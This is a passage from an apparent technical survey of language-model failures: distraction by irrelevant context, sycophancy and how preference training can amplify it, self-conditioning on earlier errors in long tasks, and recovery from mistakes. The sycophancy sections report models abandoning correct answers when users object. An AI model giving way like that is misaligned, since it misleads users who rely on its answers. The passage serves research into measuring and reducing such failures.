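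Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Rodionov and colleagues trained the first Olmo checkpoint further on examples that included irrelevant text, which nearly restored the length of its reasoning but not its effectiveness. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated chat, the model wrote 2,606 tokens of reasoning, compared with 2,869 without the chat, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%.

When a question followed text from Shakespeare, a prompt demanding maximum effort raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.9 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.7, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 2.2. Their reasoning was still much shorter than with the same prompt and no Shakespeare text.

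### Text that resembles the question

Shi and colleagues (2023) found that adding irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems sharply lowered the accuracy of the models of the time. Newer models are less affected by irrelevant material in mathematics problems. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 87.7% of AIME competition problems without distractors and 83.2% with distractors written to resemble the task. Its accuracy fell far more on questions that depend on documents or tools.

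The NoisyBench test combines eleven existing datasets on document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears alone, with an unrelated document, with an unrelated chat, or with a distractor that a model wrote for that question. This last type, called a hard negative, looks relevant but doesn't help answer the question. The table shows the average scores of four models from 2025.

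| Model | Alone | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Resembling the task | Relative drop in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40.5% |

These are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight:

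harmonic mean = 11 / (1/score₁ + 1/score₂ + … + 1/score₁₁)

The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50, but their harmonic mean is 18. Gemini's ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0, a relative drop of 29%, compared with 38% for its harmonic mean. The largest drop in the study was 80.6%, in the harmonic mean of a small DeepSeek model. It came mostly from one customer-service task, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's ordinary average still fell by 45%.

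Gemini's score fell much more on some tests than on others. Distractors resembling the task lowered it from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining several documents, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on another search test. On BBQ, which measures social bias, they lowered it from 94.0 to 60.5. Lee and colleagues attribute that drop to random material, but their table shows that an unrelated document lowered the score only to 90.0.

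Giving the models tools such as a search function and a calculator raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on questions with distractors. One likely reason for the drop is that an agent's mistaken conclusion from one step becomes context for the next, a problem covered in the next section.

### Why similar text lengthens the reasoning

Lee and colleagues found that models were less accurate and reasoned longer when the distractor more closely resembled the question. Text from Shakespeare, in contrast, had shortened their reasoning. Both results make sense if a model can immediately dismiss an unrelated play but has to examine a passage that might contain the answer.

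Two details support this explanation. In NoisyBench, longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs, so the distractors' length wasn't what made the models write more. The olympiad lemmas also shortened reasoning as much as Shakespeare did, even though they shared a subject with the problems. A text apparently lengthens reasoning only if it seems relevant to the particular question. However, Lee and colleagues compared different questions, and some of those with very similar distractors may have been harder. A cleaner experiment would keep the question fixed and vary only how closely the distractor resembles it.

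Training models to reason more could make them more vulnerable to irrelevant material if they examine it while they reason. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with images in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, where they added a true but irrelevant detail to 506 images used in questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points of accuracy, while five reasoning models that other groups had trained from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. In the Qwen3-VL-8B family, the ordinary version lost 1.2 points and the thinking version lost 4.0. Blur and noise affected the related models about equally, so worse perception doesn't explain the gap.

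### Rewarding the model for finding the useful part

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a right answer whether the model found it in the supplied text or remembered it. Lee and colleagues added a second reward. The model must copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and it earns the extra reward if a judge model finds that this part matches a reference.

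They compared this with three other approaches: a prompt for working with long documents, supervised fine-tuning on examples with distractors, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. These are the harmonic means on NoisyBench with distractors resembling the task:

| Approach | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 27.5 |
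| Reward for the answer only | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the helpful information | 33.4 | 44.4 |

The combined reward worked best for both models. Rewarding answers alone produced 6.9 points of the smaller model's 8.8-point improvement, but the second reward produced 2.1 points of the larger model's 2.8-point improvement.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of fine-tuning to forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. When Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo, they avoided this by using a very low learning rate, which limits how much each example changes the weights.

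The extra reward can only be used with training examples in which the helpful information is known in advance. It is also given for mentioning that information, so a model could copy the right passage and still answer from memory, as in the experiments on citations. But the share of reasoning that followed distractors also fell during training, so the model seems to have learned more than how to fill in the marked part.

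### How preference training can reward agreement

A user's comment such as "I think the answer is B" can distract a model by suggesting an answer. A sycophantic model goes along with the suggestion even when it is wrong, sometimes without mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, because raters may like responses that agree with the user.

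Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this would happen. Their argument starts from the formula for ideal preference training given earlier, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). Suppose a user states something false, and the old model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses that agree, and m₀ the average over responses that correct the user. The new probability of agreeing is

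p_new = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Subtracting p gives the change:

p_new − p = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

So agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training changes little if the old model almost never agreed. Suppose β is 0.1 and agreeing responses all earn 0.1 more reward than corrections, so that m₁/m₀ is about 2.7. Training will then raise the rate of agreement with the false statement from 20% to 40% in one model, but from 1% to only 2.7% in another.

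Gentle training makes the type of response with the higher average reward more common. Strong training can do the opposite, because it favors the few responses with the highest rewards. For example, if every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.1 and 10% score 0.5, agreement averages −0.04. Gentle training (β = 1) then makes agreement slightly rarer, but strong training (β = 0.1) makes it much more common, because m₁ is about 15 and m₀ is 1.

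The rewards come from raters. If their choices fit the usual scoring model, agreement earns more on average when this quantity, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, is positive:

log(share of raters who prefer agreement / share who prefer the correction)

A few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If 55% of raters prefer agreement in each of nine pairs, but only 5% do in a tenth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement is −0.11, so the reward favors correction.

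To find out how often real scoring models score agreement higher than correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. Public scoring models gave agreement the higher average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

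Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false statement:

penalty = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the example with 20% agreement, the penalty is 0.1, which exactly cancels the advantage. They prove that the penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model (in KL divergence) that stops agreement from rising. They haven't tested the penalty in training, which would require a reliable way to detect agreement with false statements.

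### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

This argument shows that preference training can increase sycophancy, but tests on open models show that much of it is present before that training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of three open models. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training.

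Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in one of the same models, Olmo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. In Yang and colleagues' most similar test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. That test used open-ended questions in mathematics and medicine and increasingly elaborate objections, some with citations. Such strong pressure may have made the model switch so often before DPO that further training could raise the rate only slightly.

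Blank and colleagues also traced the rise to half of the DPO data rather than to human raters. This half paired a preferred response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. None of the examples showed a model giving in, but a model trained on this half gave in at a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate was 0.6%. Since the responses were otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that DPO can pass on a difference between two models even when no single example displays it.

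*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy, following a claim placed before the question and abandoning an answer after an objection. Every base model tested followed such claims. Base models largely did not abandon their answers after an objection, but every post-trained version did so more often than its base model.

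Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found both behaviors before post-training in most of the 30 model lineages they followed. They wrote the model's first answer and asked for moral judgments, while Yao and colleagues used factual questions that the model had answered correctly. Models may more easily give up an answer that they did not write. Training data also matters. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra probability of giving way to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after instruction data was added late in pretraining. Across lineages, post-training then raised or lowered this extra probability, typically by about 0.11.

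### How often current models give way

The most thorough recent measurements are in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, mostly without visible reasoning. Each model judged whether an action in a short story was wrong, the user replied, and the model answered again. In a control, they removed only the user's reply. The table shows how much the reply increased the rate at which four of the models changed their verdict, in percentage points.

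| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly doubts the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model that resists a stated opinion may still change its answer in response to simple doubt, and models' rankings on the two were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers in response to either. A single sycophancy rate is therefore of little use for judging a model unless it is reported with the wording of the objection.

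These stories have no agreed answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang repeated the test on arithmetic, where answers are either right or wrong. When given an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It usually redid the calculation in writing, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. When its replies showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's switches to wrong answers.

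### When following the user is reasonable

A user's opinion is often evidence about the correct answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the user picks the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If the user picks B, the odds of B against any other option rise by a factor of 7. A model that had given 60% to A and 20% to B should switch to B, because the odds of B against A become 7 × 20/60, or about 2.3 to 1. A model that had given 95% to A and 2% to B should stay with A, because the odds become only about 0.15 to 1.

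Yao and colleagues found that a claim from a professor shifted every base model's answers more than a claim from an unreliable source, and this remained true after post-training. The models responded less sensibly to objections. When the user objected and named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence. The commercial models that Huang and Zhang tested did better, shifting far more on stories where their own verdicts had varied between attempts.

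A user's objection without a reason gives little evidence about whether the answer is right, but it can justify checking the answer again, as in Sonnet's recalculations. Users are the authority on other matters, such as their own diet, and a model trained to resist users in general might adapt to them less.

Resistance can also go too far when users need support. *FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy over several turns and, separately, whether models affirm the user when the situation warrants it. A prompt telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to be factual cut its sycophancy failures from 64% of conversations to 7%, but raised its failures to give warranted support from 5.5% to 41.8%. A more balanced prompt kept support failures at or below 1.8% in the four models tested with it, while sycophancy stayed well below its original level. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 8.2% of conversations with the balanced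 prompt, compared with 3.1% with the factual one.

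## How early errors persist

A distractor can also come from the model itself. An agent that copies a wrong figure at the third step of a task still has that figure in its context at the thirtieth, and the error may make further errors more likely.

### The simplest model of a long task

Suppose that every step of a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs an error. The chance of completing t steps without a mistake is then pᵗ. To find the length that the model completes with probability s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms:

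t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though it looks like a small gain on a test of single steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude that tests of short tasks understate progress. They measured the longest list of numbers that several models of the time could each add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per number, which would be hard to distinguish with a test of single additions.

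The same formula can support pessimism, because pᵗ always shrinks towards zero as t grows. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he called models that write one token at a time "doomed" on one of his slides.

Neither assumption holds for real models. They recover from some errors, as Jia and Mu's experiments with altered reasoning steps showed. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps but, once wrong, has a 10% chance of recovering at each later step. Its chance of being on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, as the task gets longer. Accuracy per step isn't constant either. If it starts at 99% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each step, the chance of a run with no errors drops below half after 29 steps instead of 69. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on which assumption fails more.

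### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues measured how accuracy changes during a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 40 and "lemon" is −15, the right replies to those two words are 40 and 25.

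The main experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model's first-turn accuracy was well above 95%.

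Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An early error therefore didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy on individual turns still fell as the runs went on.

One possible reason is that the context gets longer. Another is self-conditioning, in which mistakes in the context make further mistakes more likely. In an ordinary run the context gets longer and collects mistakes at the same time, so the experimenters rewrote the history. They replaced the model's past answers with answers in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. This gives two differences:

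- loss from length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history
- loss from self-conditioning = accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history − accuracy at turn 100 after a history with errors

The second difference is between two histories of equal length, so length can't explain it. Accuracy fell in both comparisons, and at turn 100 it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

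Self-conditioning affects how much of a model's remaining work goes wrong after its first mistake. It can't cause the first mistake, because until then the model has no mistakes of its own in its context. It therefore doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B fails to get through 15 turns without an error.

### Larger models and thinking models

With a correct history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But all three got worse as the history contained more errors. Increasing model size therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least for 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. One reason may be that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps them learn from worked examples but also makes them more likely to continue a series of mistakes.

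Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

It isn't clear which part of thinking mode prevents self-conditioning. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't stop it, so written reasoning alone isn't enough. The thinking models had also gone through reinforcement learning, and the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier reasoning from the ordinary models' histories too made those models stop reasoning altogether, which prevented a clean comparison.

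The thinking models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the errors by ignoring those answers, without recognizing any of them as wrong. Ignoring earlier answers would help less in a task where they contain something the model needs. Removing all but the most recent turns also helped an ordinary model, Gemma 3 12B, but the running sum is unusually well suited to removing turns because only the latest total matters.

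Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in agents' failures on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that call for web searches and other tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers based these judgments on logs and did not compare them with runs that used a rewritten history. An agent may repeat a failed action because it has no better idea, rather than because the earlier failure is in its context.

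### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete requests into pieces and had another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

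The 15 models scored an average of 39% lower, in relative terms, when they got a request in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be 28%, but the full results support the larger figure.) The six tasks included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the new wording didn't cause the drop.

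Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each request ten times. The score near the top of a model's range fell by only 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that could do the task often did, but its success depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

Premature answers seem to be part of the reason. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. Early answerers did worse even though they had more attempts and a conversation ended successfully as soon as any answer was right. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model that answers early guesses the missing details and then holds on to those guesses. Solutions grew longer with each attempt, which supports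 this explanation. Even among entirely correct programs, those from piecemeal conversations were 27% longer.

However, the timing of the answers was not randomized, and some requests may both lead to early answers and be harder to get right. A better test would make the same model wait before answering a random half of the requests.

Reasoning models did no better than others. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its original performance and DeepSeek-R1 61%, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode. This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiment, but each turn of the running sum gives the model everything it needs for the next step, whereas in a piecemeal request the model has to notice that something is missing. The reasoning models' longer replies also gave them more room to make assumptions.

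Later studies found similar drops in other settings, though not in every model. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses follow-up questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so these figures are weaker evidence than a comparison on identical tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search for documents before they answer. Some lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded the question into clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its performance.

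### The effect of the earlier conversation

Laban and colleagues also ran a version in which the user's last message restates every piece. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the request arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

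In the second and fourth rows, the final message contains the same information. The only difference is the preceding conversation, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18. The cause could be the extra length or the content of the model's own replies.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the model's past replies directly by running 103 of the arithmetic problems from the same study, once with the full conversation in the context and once with each past reply replaced by a short placeholder. Removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail early in the full conversation and kept using it. In another, it had carried faulty reasoning through several turns and so declared the problem impossible.

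Huang and colleagues give an example of what they call context pollution, involving UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for drawing complex data as a flat map. A user asked GPT-5.2 for code to make a UMAP plot, and the model chose a measure of distance called Jaccard. The user then wrote "Use TSNE instead", and the new code kept the Jaccard setting. When its earlier replies were removed, the model wrote t-SNE code without that setting. Huang and colleagues count the setting as a bug because they say the standard t-SNE software can't use it. The example clearly shows one reply affecting the next, but the software's documentation appears to allow Jaccard distance, so the setting may have been harmless or even sensible.

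Another of their examples is a definite error. Qwen3-4B, writing about novels with child narrators, listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, both of which have adult narrators. When the user asked for a new abstract and supplied a text that mentioned neither book, the model listed them again.

A judge model found pollution, meaning something carried over from an earlier reply, in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused it, not their length. But a model can hardly carry something over from replies that have been removed. The test also had no control in which the model answered again with its history unchanged, and some cases might have disappeared then too.

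### Summaries often work as well as full replies

Most ordinary conversations are less demanding than a problem revealed piece by piece. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations and had four models write the later replies with different versions of the history. Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the replies written with summaries about equal or better on quality for three of the four models, and on staying on topic for all four.

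Part of the explanation is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Keeping full replies in the context could also cause errors. One user asked for a new function to split Hebrew text, specifying its name and inputs. The model reproduced a function from the first turn when that turn's 36,000-character reply was in its context, but wrote the requested function when it had only a summary.

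Removing all past replies usually lowered quality somewhat, since people ask about particular things in them, such as "the second one". The past replies in the main experiment also came from the original conversations, not from the models being tested, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models can do without much of the history than that they suffer from their own mistakes.

### How much of the loss comes from the model's own replies

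The largest test so far suggests that past replies explain only a modest part of the loss on average. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the piecemeal experiment with five models. Performance fell by 13.7 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 in Grok 4.5, 19.3 in GPT-4o, 21.1 in DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 in Qwen3-14B. The researchers then replaced every past reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had each model write its final answer again.

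The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering about a seventh of the average loss. This average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores by 22 points on tasks that require calling software functions and lowered them by 13 on programming, where an earlier reply often contains a useful draft. DeepSeek's average fell by 15 points.

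Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because many of these conversations had scored zero and couldn't score lower, and models' answers vary between runs. The researchers therefore reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with and without a replaced reply. Replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation unchanged, so the replies themselves affect the result.

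Most replies made no difference to how the conversation turned out, and early ones mattered only slightly more than late ones. A bad first answer can make a conversation go wrong, but the first answer usually isn't the cause when one does.

### When errors grow with the square of the length

Before chat assistants existed, theorists worked on a related problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies the actions of an expert, such as a driver. The learner practices only in situations the expert reaches, so its first mistake may put it in a situation its training didn't cover, such as being halfway off the road.

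Suppose the learner has a chance ε of going wrong at each step while it is on the expert's path, and in the worst case gets everything wrong afterwards. A first mistake at step 1 of T then costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

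The result depends on the learner being unable to recover. If it always gets back on the path within five steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most 5 × ε × T, which is 0.5 for a task of 100 steps. This bound only doubles when the task length doubles. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) achieved this slower growth with DAgger, a method in which the expert also says what to do in situations the learner got itself into.

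Foster, Block and Misra (2024) weakened the result further in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They showed that errors can grow in proportion to length even when the learner only copies correct examples. This holds when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner can represent the expert's behavior, applies one rule at every step, and trains on log probability, as language models do. The reason is that longer demonstrations contain more examples. If demonstrations of 200 steps halve the error rate per step, the expected number of wrong steps in the calculation above is about 10 instead of 20.

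Language models also differ from the learner in the original argument because their training text contains plenty of mistakes and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains them on their own attempts. Error growth with the square of the length is therefore a worst case rather than a forecast. The argument also doesn't explain the running-sum result, where the next addition is no harder after a mistake than before it.

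### Treating one's own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem, which affects even a perfect predictor. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

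As a predictor, the model does well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2.

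Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it puts this choice into the same formula, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, meaning an action whose cause the model knows to be unrelated to the location of the prize. The model would then have opened box 1 with the same probability q in either case:

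P(prize in 1 | model opens 1) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

Under Bayes' rule, the expert's choice has an infinite likelihood ratio, while the model's own choice has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. In both cases, what the model finds when it opens the box is evidence.

The mistake can outweigh real evidence. In another example, an expert repeatedly picks one of five slot machines, choosing the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall by a factor of 3. But if the model treats its own pick as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds then double after a loss, making the model more likely to pick machine 3 again.

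In three simulated runs, a model that made this mistake found the best machine, machine 1, only once. In another run it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, and in the remaining run it settled mostly on machine 2. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it came to favor machine 1 in all three runs.

### Does this explain the experiments?

The first section's formula for a model's output allows the same kind of mistake, because the model's own words enter it just as a document's do. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so text that names Maxwell is normally good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. The model's guess isn't good evidence, but it affects the next token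 in the same way. This would fit the overconfidence that models show in answers attributed to them.

With one more assumption, the argument also covers the running sum. Suppose a model's training text comes from careful writers, who get 99% of such additions right, and careless ones, who get 70% right, and that the odds of a text's writer being careless start at 1 to 99. Each error in the text multiplies those odds by 0.30/0.01 = 30. Ignoring the correct answers in between, a good predictor would put the chance that the next addition is right at about 99% with no errors in the text, 92% after one error and 73% after two. A model that writes whatever it predicts would then make more mistakes after its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, describing a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

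This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has established it. Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion should matter little when the rest of the context settles the question. Yet GPT-4o lost 14 points even when the user's last message restated the whole request, so something else probably contributes, such as length or copying of earlier text. The explanation also doesn't predict that early guesses will sometimes help, as the earlier drafts did in programming.

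The strongest support would come from the effect of training. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly training idealized models on their own actions removes the delusion, and they confirm the improvement in small networks that play simple games. If the same holds for language models, reinforcement learning should reduce self-conditioning. The results for Qwen3's thinking models fit that prediction, but those models also had their earlier thinking removed from the context, which could also explain the results. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the rewritten-history test on checkpoints from just before and just after reinforcement learning, with the same parts of the history visible to both.

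## What lets a model recover from an error

To recover from an error, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and continue correctly from there. It can fail at any of these. A model that counts two hotel nights instead of three in a travel budget may never detect the error. It may identify the total as too low but attribute the error to the train fare, or it may find the hotel line and miscalculate it again.

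### Why the repair rate matters

As the last section's example showed, a model that sometimes recovers can be on track for most of a long task. In general, suppose that at each step a model goes wrong with probability e if it is on track, and gets back on track with probability r if it is in error. Let x be the share of time it spends in error in the long run. Moves into error must then balance moves out of it:

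(1 − x) × e = x × r, so x = e / (e + r)

For a model that goes wrong at 2% of steps (e = 0.02), this gives:

| Repair rate r | Long-run share of time in error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 9% |

Only the ratio of the repair rate r to the error rate e matters, so doubling r helps as much as halving e. Without any repair, halving e only delays the problem.

The repair rate is itself a product:

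r = P(notices) × P(locates, once it has noticed) × P(continues correctly, once it has located)

If the steps needed for recovery have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, their product, r, is 0.2. If the model notices only 5% of its errors, r falls to 0.02, and the share of time in error rises from 9% to 50%. Real rates aren't constant, as self-conditioning shows, but because the probabilities multiply, one weak step is enough to make recovery unlikely.

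### Noticing an error while writing

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems. After each step, the models stated their confidence in that step and, separately, that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution. Theron used only problems that a model solved on some attempts and not on others, which left 2,017 solutions with an error.

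At the first error, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of these errors in Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 1.6% in each of the other three models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence barely separated sound from faulty reasoning (an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

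Theron then cut the solutions off right after the first error, changed both percentages to 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another version, Theron kept the percentages the same and added a sentence in the model's voice pointing out the faulty step, such as "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error." Theron also changed the percentages after correct steps, to measure the harm from false alarms. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

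| Model | Wrong step, marked 95% | Wrong step, marked 10% | Wrong step, named as an error | Right step, marked 95% | Right step, marked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
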